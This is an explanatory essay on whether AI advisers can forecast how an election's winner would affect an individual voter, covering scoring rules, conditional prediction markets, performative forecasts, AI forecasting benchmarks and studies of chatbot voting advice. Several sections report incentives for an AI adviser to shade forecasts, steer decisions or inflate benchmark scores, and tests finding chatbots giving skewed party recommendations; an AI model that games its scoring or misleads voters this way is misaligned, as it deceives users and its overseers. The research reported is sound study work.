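Someone's future income can be very hard to predict even when the effect of one law on it is nearly certain. When the Dutch coalition planned to lower the maximum disability benefit, people at the maximum could tell that the cut would hurt them without forecasting their whole budget. The uncertainty was whether the plan would become law. A rent increase or a new illness would have come with or without the cut, so it would not have changed how much they would lose from the cut. Household calculators also rely on other events being the same with or without a policy.

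The right to live and work in a country is an even clearer case. After Spain's 2004 election, the new Socialist government gave legal status to around 600,000 immigrants, which affected each of them far more than a one or two percent change in income would have. Most of them could not vote in that election, but a husband or wife might have been able to. That voter would still have had to judge whether the conservatives would have done the same, since they had run amnesties in 2000 and 2001.

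Suppose that 95 out of 100 families in this position would get papers if A won, and 5 out of 100 if B won. By the formula for the 60% and 50% example, between 90 and 95 families would get papers only if A won, and at most 5 only if B won. The ranges are narrow because the two figures are close to 100% and 0%, so in this case an average for people like you is close to a forecast for you.

Such cases are easiest to recognise when a written rule covers the person's situation and the parties openly disagree about it. A chatbot may be well placed to find them because it can ask about details a general survey might not record, such as a pending residence application or a particular benefit. Even so, a near-certain forecast about a residence permit covers only the permit, and the family might still pay more tax or wait longer for a doctor under A. For a voter with a secure job, no benefits and no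 pending application, perhaps no single rule matters much, and then the adviser can offer only averages.

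## Can a forecast of this kind be checked after the election?

If a chatbot gave a voter a 38% chance that her income would fall under party A, and A won, she will at least be able to tell from her payslips by the end of the term whether it fell. People grade forecasts of rain and football results against what happened, so it seems natural to grade this one the same way.

### How to grade an ordinary forecast

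A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. Scoring rules, which grade a probability once the outcome is known, therefore measure how far off she was. They go back to Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. For a yes-or-no event, his rule is:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

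The rule also rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, her expected score is 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call such a rule "proper". One day's score is mostly luck, but over hundreds of days the scores separate good forecasters from bad ones. So does calibration, which here means that it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave 70%.

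An adviser who tells a voter how she would fare under each party makes two forecasts, perhaps a 38% chance that her income will fall if party A wins and a 25% chance if party B wins. If A wins, only the first forecast can ever be checked. Even forecasts about the winning party can be tested only rarely, since a country with a national election every four years holds 25 in a century. Asking millions of voters how they fared adds less than it seems to, because a recession lowers many incomes at once, so their answers together amount to little more than one test.

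### Two correct forecasts and no effect

Even a forecaster who passed the test for both parties, over as many elections as anyone liked, could mislead the voter. Imagine a country where the winner has no effect on anyone's income. The probability of a recession around election time is 0.3. Voters prefer A in hard times, so A wins 80% of the elections held in a recession and 40% of the others. A voter's income then falls with probability 0.6 if there is a recession and 0.2 if there isn't, whoever governs. In 1,000 such elections, the typical results would be:

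| | Elections | A wins | Her income falls after A wins | B wins | Her income falls after B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 300 | 240 | 144 | 60 | 36 |
| No recession | 700 | 280 | 56 | 420 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 520 | 200 | 480 | 120 |

Her income falls after 200 of A's 520 victories, or 38%, and after 120 of B's 480, or 25%. These are the correct conditional forecasts. A voter who heard them would probably vote for B to avoid a fall in income, but electing A harms nobody. Her risk is 60% in a recession and 20% otherwise, whichever party wins. The forecasts differ only because A is more likely to win during a recession.

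Grading can also favor the adviser who gives the voter the wrong answer. An adviser who understood that the winner makes no difference might tell her that the risk is 32% either way, which is the right answer for someone deciding how to vote. That adviser would average 0.218, while the adviser who said 38% and 25% would average 0.213, and lower is better. Under Brier's rule, any information that helps predict the outcome improves the average score, and the winner's name helps because it is a clue about the economy.

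In practice, nobody would be able to confirm the two numbers. After any one victory for A, the share of voters with falling incomes would be about 60% or about 20%, never the average of 38%. Estimating that average to within five percentage points would take about 61 victories for A, or about 470 years of elections.

An adviser who knew whether there was a recession could give separate forecasts for each case, 60% under both parties or 20% under both, and the false difference would disappear. This works only if the adviser knows about every circumstance that affects both the vote and people's incomes. Voters may notice a loss of overtime months before any statistic records a recession.

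### Bets on each winner

Economists have considered using betting markets for this kind of forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 38 cents implies a probability of about 38%. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel and refund all bets unless another event, such as A winning, happens first. In a 2002 set of slides, *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson listed the choice of US president among the decisions that such markets could inform, and GDP per person and unemployment among the outcomes.

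Hanson also proposed futarchy, a form of government based on these markets. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes it, the public decides democratically what it wants and how to measure it, and the government adopts the policies that market prices indicate will achieve it. Bets on a rejected policy are void because, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out, their condition can never occur.

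In the recession example, a contract on the voter's income falling would trade at 38 cents in the market for A's victory and 25 cents in the market for B's. Even traders who knew that the winner has no effect on the voter's income would have no reason to correct these prices, because anyone who sold the A contract at 32 cents would lose about 6 cents on average whenever A won. Hanson's *Conditional close election markets* makes the same point using war deaths. If voters prefer Republicans when a war is looming, market prices will imply more war deaths under a Republican even if Republicans would cause fewer.

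The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, states the objection in the notation of causal statistics. A conditional market estimates P(Y | A), the probability of Y given that A happens, but a decision requires P(Y | do(A)), the probability of Y if someone brings A about. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point earlier, using the example of an American presidential election in which futarchy leads to the wrong choice.

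Dynomight's best-known illustration has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays a dollar for heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but B's contract is the better purchase if traders are likely to learn which way B always lands before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the buyer collects a dollar. Otherwise, its price drops and the buyer gets a refund. Somebody who pays 90 cents for B's contract therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no chance of losing anything. When a user of the betting site Manifold ran this market, the price of coin B rose to about 90%.

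Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts solves the problem as long as the organiser cancels bets whenever the price ends below some threshold. Two traders may agree on what will happen if a policy goes ahead and disagree only about what would have happened in the cases where the organiser cancels. Every bet then has the same expected payout under both traders' beliefs, so no bet can reveal which belief a trader holds. Grading an election adviser after the vote has a similar limit, since no score depends on what would have happened under the loser.

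In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased but attributes this to timing. The bias appears when information that comes out after traders set a price influences the decision. He would avoid it by announcing exactly when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade beforehand. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he calls the problem rare overall.

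His remedy suits a company board better than an election. If traders knew for certain that a recession had begun, both contracts in the example would correctly trade at 60 cents. If traders were only 90% sure, but voters could feel the recession, A would trade at 58 cents and B at 50 cents. Tens of millions of voters can't put everything they know about their own circumstances into a market before polling day. The problem isn't rare in elections either, because voters tend to throw out governments in bad times.

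*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias survives even if the market makes the decision. Its example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square costing half a billion dollars. Traders know the statue is a waste, but they expect it to be approved only if the economy looks strong. A contract on national welfare that counts only if the bull is built is therefore worth more than one that counts only if it isn't, so the market approves the bull.

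### Leaving some decisions to chance

Randomly choosing between the options removes the bias, because a coin toss is unrelated to the state of the economy. The organiser need not randomise every decision. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 19, the organiser returns everyone's money and decides freely, using the market's prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides.

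It matters that the bets count only after a random decision. Suppose the country in the recession example chose its winner by coin toss in 5% of elections, but bets counted in every election. The contracts would still trade at about 38 and 25 cents, because the other 95% of elections would mostly determine the prices. If bets counted only in the elections settled by coin toss, both contracts would trade at 32 cents.

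One practical objection is that few traders will study a question if their bets are very likely to be cancelled. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes random decisions in as few as 0.1% of cases, and would compensate by offering traders a thousand times as much money when their bets count. Another objection is that rich participants could exploit the system. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical contractor that props up the price of its own bid in a market where 1% of decisions are random and officials otherwise follow the price 80% of the time. The contractor wins the work about 79% of the time and risks its money only 0.5% of the time. Defenders reply that larger subsidies would give other traders an equal incentive to bet against the contractor.

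None of this would help much with an election, because no country will choose its president at random to test a forecast. Governments can randomise policies, though. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, and a ministry could pilot a new benefit in randomly chosen towns.

For elections, Hanson would rely on chance for the randomisation. In *Conditional close election markets*, bets count only if the chosen party wins by a tiny margin. As in the close-election comparisons of governors, a recession should then be about as likely after a win for A as after a win for B, so the difference between the prices should reflect the effect of who wins. He counted six American presidential elections out of 57 that were won by less than 1% of the vote. A bet on one party would therefore count about 5% of the time, and the forecast could be tested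 about once every 38 years. Dynomight adds that a close result can itself have consequences. If B's candidate would dispute a narrow defeat and cause riots, the price for A would include the risk of unrest that a clear victory would have avoided.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but political forecasts can. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that forecasts of who will win made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. How much this matters in real elections is disputed. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that polls probably don't influence voters much in a contest between two opposing parties, though they might in a primary with many similar candidates. According to *Price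 as Focal Point* (2026), a market price may also influence donors, journalists and campaigns, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of other news at the time.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a forecast that keeps a favourite's supporters at home:

new chance = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

The favourite's chance of winning is p if nobody publishes a forecast, and f is the published forecast. A more extreme forecast makes the race closer. If p is 90% and a forecaster publishes 90%, the favourite's chance after publication, w, falls to 64%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong.

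The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in the 1920s that such feedback made reliable economic forecasts impossible. But according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, economists in the 1950s argued that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that matches the outcome it causes. In this model that forecast is 77.7%.

However, scoring rules don't reward the forecaster for finding the forecast that stays accurate once published. If she publishes 77.7%, she can expect a Brier score of 0.173. If she publishes 70%, the favourite's chance rises to 84%. Her forecast is then 14 points off, but her expected score improves to 0.156 because the race is more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that when forecasts have influence, the best-scoring forecast generally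 isn't the honest one. In their simulations, the error was often larger than 5% to 10%.

Forecasts about households can influence governments as well as voters. The Dutch government added its support package for 2027 after the planning bureau forecast a fall in purchasing power. If the forecast helped prompt the package, the government's response made it inaccurate, and a scoring rule would penalise it even though it was useful.

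A forecast can also be accurate because it helped cause the harm it predicted. Suppose a popular chatbot warned that A's victory would lead to layoffs, and employers who believed it stopped hiring as soon as A won. If the resulting slump led to layoffs, the forecast would get a good score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts for events that their forecasts influence, but that these forecasts are not always desirable.

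### When the advice decides which forecast gets graded

If people act on an adviser's forecasts, the adviser can influence which forecasts can later be checked. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers and uses a conditional market to forecast whether each would finish a project on time. The market puts developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%, and it pays experts for improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If he reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's figure was already right. He does better by raising A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below it, so that the manager hires A and he is paid for improving A's forecast.

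*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that grading an adviser on accuracy also favours recommendations whose results are easy to predict. Suppose a voter's income would certainly fall under A and would have a 60% chance of rising under B. An adviser who recommends A and predicts a fall gets a perfect Brier score of 0. An adviser who makes the better recommendation, B, and honestly forecasts a 60% chance of a rise can expect a worse score of 0.24.

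Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to give the adviser a share in the result, much as a company might pay a consultant in stock. An adviser whose reward rises with the voter's income would have an incentive to recommend the party that is better for her. They also prove that such a scheme can reward honesty only about the best option and its expected value, not about details such as the chance of losing a job. The reward would still depend on luck, since an adviser who recommended party A just before a recession would receive a low reward even if party B would have been worse.

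Chen and colleagues found a way to reward honest forecasts about every option. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving each option some chance of being picked, and the forecast's score is divided by the chance of the option picked. A forecast about an option with a 5% chance then counts twenty times as much if that option is chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) uses this rule for bets on whether scientific findings will hold up, because researchers have the resources to repeat only a few of the studies. Chen and colleagues also proved that no such scheme works if any option has no chance of being chosen.

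More recent work has two forecasters compete. In Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each gets its own score minus its rival's, and the decision maker makes the right choice if the two forecasters have the same beliefs. But Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) note in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that this arrangement strictly rewards honesty only about the action taken. Honesty about the other actions does not affect the forecasters' payoffs. Two copies of one AI model would have the same beliefs, but they would also make the same mistakes.

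One conversation with one voter almost never decides an election, so these bad incentives are weak for an adviser with few users. They would matter more for a chatbot that advised millions of people and whose developer trained it on the accuracy of its election forecasts. They would be worse still if the chatbot's owner cared who won. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision.

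### Testing an adviser on effects that researchers can measure

Researchers could test an AI adviser by asking it to predict measurable differences between similar groups. For example, a government might give an extra 300 a month to a random half of 4,000 poor families, and the AI would predict how the two halves will differ after two years. It could also predict how unemployment will differ between states that one party barely wins and states that it barely loses. The AI must make its predictions before the results are published, because a model that has read the results can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

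This is the only available way to directly check forecasts of effects. If an AI predicted the results of a hundred unseen trials much better than a simple rule of thumb, that would be good reason to trust its estimates of average effects for similar policies. Few such tests exist so far. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports an attempt in which traders bet on only two randomised experiments, which one person ran on himself to test a time-management method and vitamin D.

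Close elections would give a weaker test than trials of policies, because the measured effects of American governors and legislatures are so small. An AI that always answered "no effect" would have been hard to beat on Dynes and Holbein's 84 estimates. The measurements are also noisy. If a governor's true effect on unemployment is 0.1 points and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the estimate can't show whether an AI that predicted 0.1 was more accurate than one that predicted zero. Accurate forecasts about governors would also be little evidence that an AI could forecast the effects of a national election, where the winners have more power and there may be no close races to learn from.

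### Grading the steps of the argument

A voter could ask for the steps in a forecast and check each one, instead of grading the whole. An adviser might say that if A wins, it will probably cut the childcare subsidy within two years, that the cut will apply to families on her income, and that her nursery will pass the cost on, so that she will pay 900 a year more. If A wins, each of these claims will have a clear answer. One term of government produces hundreds of bills and price changes, so an adviser could build a record within a few years instead of a few centuries. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a related approach, in which experts are paid for forecasts of things that anyone can observe whichever action the decision maker chooses.

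A good record on the individual steps of its forecasts would show that the adviser understands how parties turn promises into laws and how laws change prices. Checking the steps would also expose weak arguments, because a forecast becomes less likely to hold with each step it depends on. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five will hold only 59% of the time.

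But the grades still cover only what happened under the winner. If A cuts the subsidy and the voter pays 900 more, every step of the forecast was right, but B might have cut it too. The cut may not even have caused the increase, since the nursery might have raised its fees anyway.

This method works best for taxes. A household calculator can work out what a voter would have owed under the old rates, and her tax bill shows what she owes under the new ones, so she can check the difference to the cent. That difference is what the new law cost her, assuming she would have earned the same without it. She can still only guess what B would have done to her taxes.

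### Publishing both forecasts and checking that they agree

An adviser could also publish forecasts for both winners before the vote, as the Dutch planning bureau does for the parties that take part in its costings. That prevents anyone from rewriting the forecasts afterwards and makes bias harder to hide where either party might win. A forecaster who exaggerated the risks under B but was accurate about A would score badly whenever B won, but nobody would detect the exaggeration in a country or state that A always wins. Even in a competitive country, the 38% and 25% in the recession example would pass this check, because both figures are correct as conditional forecasts.

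Some errors are visible without waiting for any result. The forecasts for the two winners must fit the overall forecast:

P(fall) = P(A wins) × P(fall | A wins) + P(B wins) × P(fall | B wins)

In the recession example this gives 0.52 × 38.5% + 0.48 × 25% = 32%. If the same chatbot put the overall chance at 45%, at least one of its numbers would be wrong, because the overall chance must lie between 25% and 38.5%. A tester could also check whether the forecast changes when the parties are listed in the opposite order, or whether the forecasts for renters and homeowners average out to the forecast for everyone. These checks take little effort, and a chatbot that fails them doesn't deserve much trust. Passing them is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

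### Why none of these tests reaches one person

Good results on unseen trials and close elections, backed by a record of correct steps, could justify trusting an AI adviser's estimates of average effects, but they could not establish that the adviser knows the effect on one voter. In the earlier example, among people exactly like her, 60% do well if A wins and 50% do well if B wins. Two advisers could agree on both figures even if one believed that A's victory would harm nobody and the other believed that it would harm 40 people in every hundred.

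If both percentages are right, the two advisers would get the same score as each other whether A or B won. They would also predict the same average in a randomised trial, and their published forecasts would be identical and so equally consistent. If one of them claimed that A's policies help renters and harm homeowners, a trial could test that, but the advisers could still disagree in the same way about voters within each group, because nobody sees how the same voter fares under both winners.

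## How well do AI systems forecast, and how good is their voting advice so far?

Nobody can grade a forecast of an election's effect on one voter. But researchers have graded many thousands of AI forecasts about things that anyone can check, such as election results, wars and interest rates. In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead, and by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had caught up. Chatbots have done worse at telling voters which party agrees with them most, though that task looks easier.

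### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A program generates some of the questions from data series, for example whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that require judgement.

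The contest uses Brier scores, so lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Those are about the scores forecasters would get if they were always off by 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively. The public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when it trailed only the superforecasters.

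The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 a system from Cassi AI and models from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final forecast.

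The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, so the newest AI systems and the humans have answered different questions. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares them with a logarithmic score:

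score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, so zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores of a team of the ten best bots. The last column of the table below converts each average into a single example.

| Season | Bots' average score | If the professionals gave 60% to what happened, the bots gave |
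|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

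The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest with about fifty questions a season, few enough for luck to play a large part. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions.

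Most of these bots are specialised systems, but voters are more likely to use an ordinary chatbot. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match the top human forecasters by the end of the year.

### What a good score can hide

Entrants in ForecastBench see the current market price next to each market question, so a system could score well by copying it. *Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters in the contest up to 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Superforecasters had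 not beaten it either.

No market quotes a price for a voter's income under party A, so an AI system has no price to copy. Questions built from data series come closer to her case because they have no betting price either, and 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in July's preliminary results. But forecasters can do well on them by looking up figures and working out how often something usually happens. There may be no such figures for her income under a government that does not yet exist.

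Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for future ones, but it can also mislead because the model's training text may include the results, or its web search may turn up an article written afterwards. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.102 without such leaks, but has access to the answer to one question in six. Its score would improve to 0.085, a gain equal to the superforecasters' whole lead of 0.017.

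*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two rounds of questions that had already resolved. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. Their live test had only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system forecast better or worse than the market.

A model may have an advantage on questions about past events even if its training data doesn't contain the answers. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, noted that in its own test on questions from the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 5 had better background on that spring's news and could search more precisely because its training ended closer to the events. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid both this problem and the risk that a model's training data contains the answers by using only questions about the future.

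### Forecasts that depend on the winner

A voter choosing between two parties needs conditional forecasts, one for each possible winner, and AI systems have been weaker at these. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before he wrote. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were working on a better measurement. FutureSearch and two rival companies already sell conditional forecasts.

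Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a voter because, as in the recession example, who wins may only be a clue to the state of the economy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests asking the AI for the causal answer directly, even though nobody could grade it afterwards. He sent a draft to FutureSearch, which then added causal forecasts to its product. He thinks an AI asked how to vote should describe the world under each candidate and leave the choice to the voter. He adds that a recession under one and a boom under the other might be enough for the voter to decide.

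One method extends the remedy from that example, separate forecasts for a recession and for normal times, to many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the country is already in recession or at war, give 1,024 combinations, and the AI compares the two possible winners within each. Asking people for 1,024 forecasts would be impractical, but an AI just needs more computing time. The method still fails if an important circumstance is missing from the list.

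Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that no studies show how well it works. No one seems to have tested an AI on the measured effects of past or present election results either. As a substitute, the Institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see both potential outcomes, which Holland showed is impossible for a real person. They can then measure how much worse an AI's causal forecasts are than its ordinary ones, if at all. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but thinks the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of forecast may be similar in both. That is a reasonable guess, but real elections can't be used to check it.

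Most forecasting contest questions resolve within months, but a term of government lasts four or five years, and technology may change a good deal in that time. Whether a voter's job will exist in 2030, for example, depends partly on progress in AI, which forecasters have predicted badly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year, and it did.

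### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments on public opinion are the closest evidence on whether an AI can forecast effects, because they compare randomly chosen groups. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, which measured 476 effects. GPT-4 simulated how people of various backgrounds would answer after reading each version of a text, and the team used the difference in answers between versions as the predicted effect.

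The effects GPT-4 predicted for experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90. This is strong evidence that the model was not just recalling results. GPT-4 is also weak by the standards of late 2026.

A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects well, but the sizes may still be wrong. If three messages shifted opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was double the true effect. GPT-4 did tend to overestimate effects. An error like the one in this example could lead a voter to expect a gain of 600 a year when the real gain would be 300.

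The outcomes were also very different from the effects of an election on a voter. Participants read a paragraph and answered a question a few minutes later, whereas a change of government affects people through laws, employers and prices over several years. A model that has learned how people talk about taxes may not have learned what a tax does to rents. Forecasting the results of unpublished trials of policies, such as the cash payments in the previous section, would be a closer test.

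### Chatbots that keep naming the same parties

Matching a voter to a party should be much easier than forecasting, because parties publish their positions. The Dutch data protection authority tested how well chatbots do this before the October 2025 election. According to *Fact check*, by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It then compared the chatbots' advice with that of two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

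The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% and 25%. The test used the same number of profiles for each of at least eleven parties, so accurate matching would have put those two first in no more than about 18% of cases. One chatbot put them first in over 80% of cases, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025).

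De León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that D66 and the VVD barely appeared in the AI voting advice, and that the CDA almost never appeared, even for voters who matched it perfectly. These three parties went on to form the government.

Before Hungary's election of April 2026, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, tested chatbots with five voter profiles. Each profile copied the positions of one of the five parties, so the right answer was known. Researchers gave the profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT on 23 March and Gemini on 24 March (Liberties, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?*, 2026). They asked for voting advice in one set of chats and for a percentage match with each party in another, and ran each profile ten times per set on each chatbot, which made 200 answers.

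When asked for voting advice, Gemini identified the governing party, Fidesz, in all ten answers to the Fidesz profile, but identified the main opposition party, Tisza, in only one of ten answers to the Tisza profile. ChatGPT identified Fidesz in five of ten answers and Tisza in none. Half of its answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as the closest match. Ten answers are few, and ChatGPT might still name Tisza a quarter of the time in a larger sample, but that would also be a poor result for a party that was about to win a two-thirds majority.

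The match percentages were unstable. Given the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialists at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. The chatbots often began by declining to tell the user how to vote, but then ranked the parties. Simon, who summarised the research for Liberties in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, suspects that this careful opening may make the rest of the answer look more trustworthy.

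### Why the advice goes wrong

One explanation is that a chatbot favours the parties that stand out in its training text. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words, so a right-wing voter gets the party that seems the safe choice on that side. This explanation fits the PVV but not JA21, a fairly new right-wing party that the chatbots recommended surprisingly often even though it gets less press coverage.

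In Hungary, the chatbots seem to have relied on outdated information about the parties. Tisza became a major force only in 2024. Every answer that ChatGPT and Gemini gave to the Tisza profile included parties that were not standing, such as Momentum. Liberties did not test whether outdated information caused these errors.

A Danish study gives some reason to doubt the common suspicion that a model's own political leaning is the main cause of skewed voting advice. In February and March 2026, University of Copenhagen researchers tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. When the models answered a Danish candidate questionnaire themselves, they landed at the centre or to the left of it. The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended the left-wing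 Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The researchers gave the models no background material, so a chatbot that searched the web might have done better.

Web search causes a separate problem, which appeared in Japan's February 2026 election. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search on: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Each profile gave a gender and a place, and either no political view or a left- or right-leaning view on one of twelve issues, for a total of 25 conditions.

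Voters' political views shifted the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details shifted them by 7 or less. If a voter opposed changing the constitution, the models were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held the same position, so the voter's views alone cannot explain the choice. When the voter stated no political views, three of the five models usually recommended the ruling Liberal Democrats, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini mostly declined to answer.

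Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read. Japan's big news organisations block AI programs from their sites, while the Communist Party keeps its own site and its newspaper, *Akahata*, open to all. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. In a separate test, models sorted 30 web addresses into news and public relations. They consistently recognised the national newspapers and broadcasters as news, but often labelled the party's paper as independent journalism.

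The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two Grok versions cited national newspapers more than anything else, yet showed the largest swings to the Communists. Gemini almost never showed its sources, so nobody can tell what it relied on. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations do not account for the differences between models. The effect appeared again on 17 March with the stronger models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that one remedy is for election commissions to publish every party's positions in machine-readable form.

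### Better than the voter's own choice?

All these tests compare a chatbot with a perfect match, but voters don't always pick their best match either. In the German study whose formula appeared earlier, Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the issue positions and priorities of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election, in batches of twenty, and asked which party each should support. They then calculated how closely each voter agreed with the recommended party and with the party that voter had chosen.

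Gemini picked a party closer to the voter's views than the voter's own choice for just over half of voters, the same party for just over a third, and one further away for about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer on the 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance. It was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Conventional voting advice applications mostly attract educated, politically interested people, so a chatbot may help the voters those tools tend to miss.

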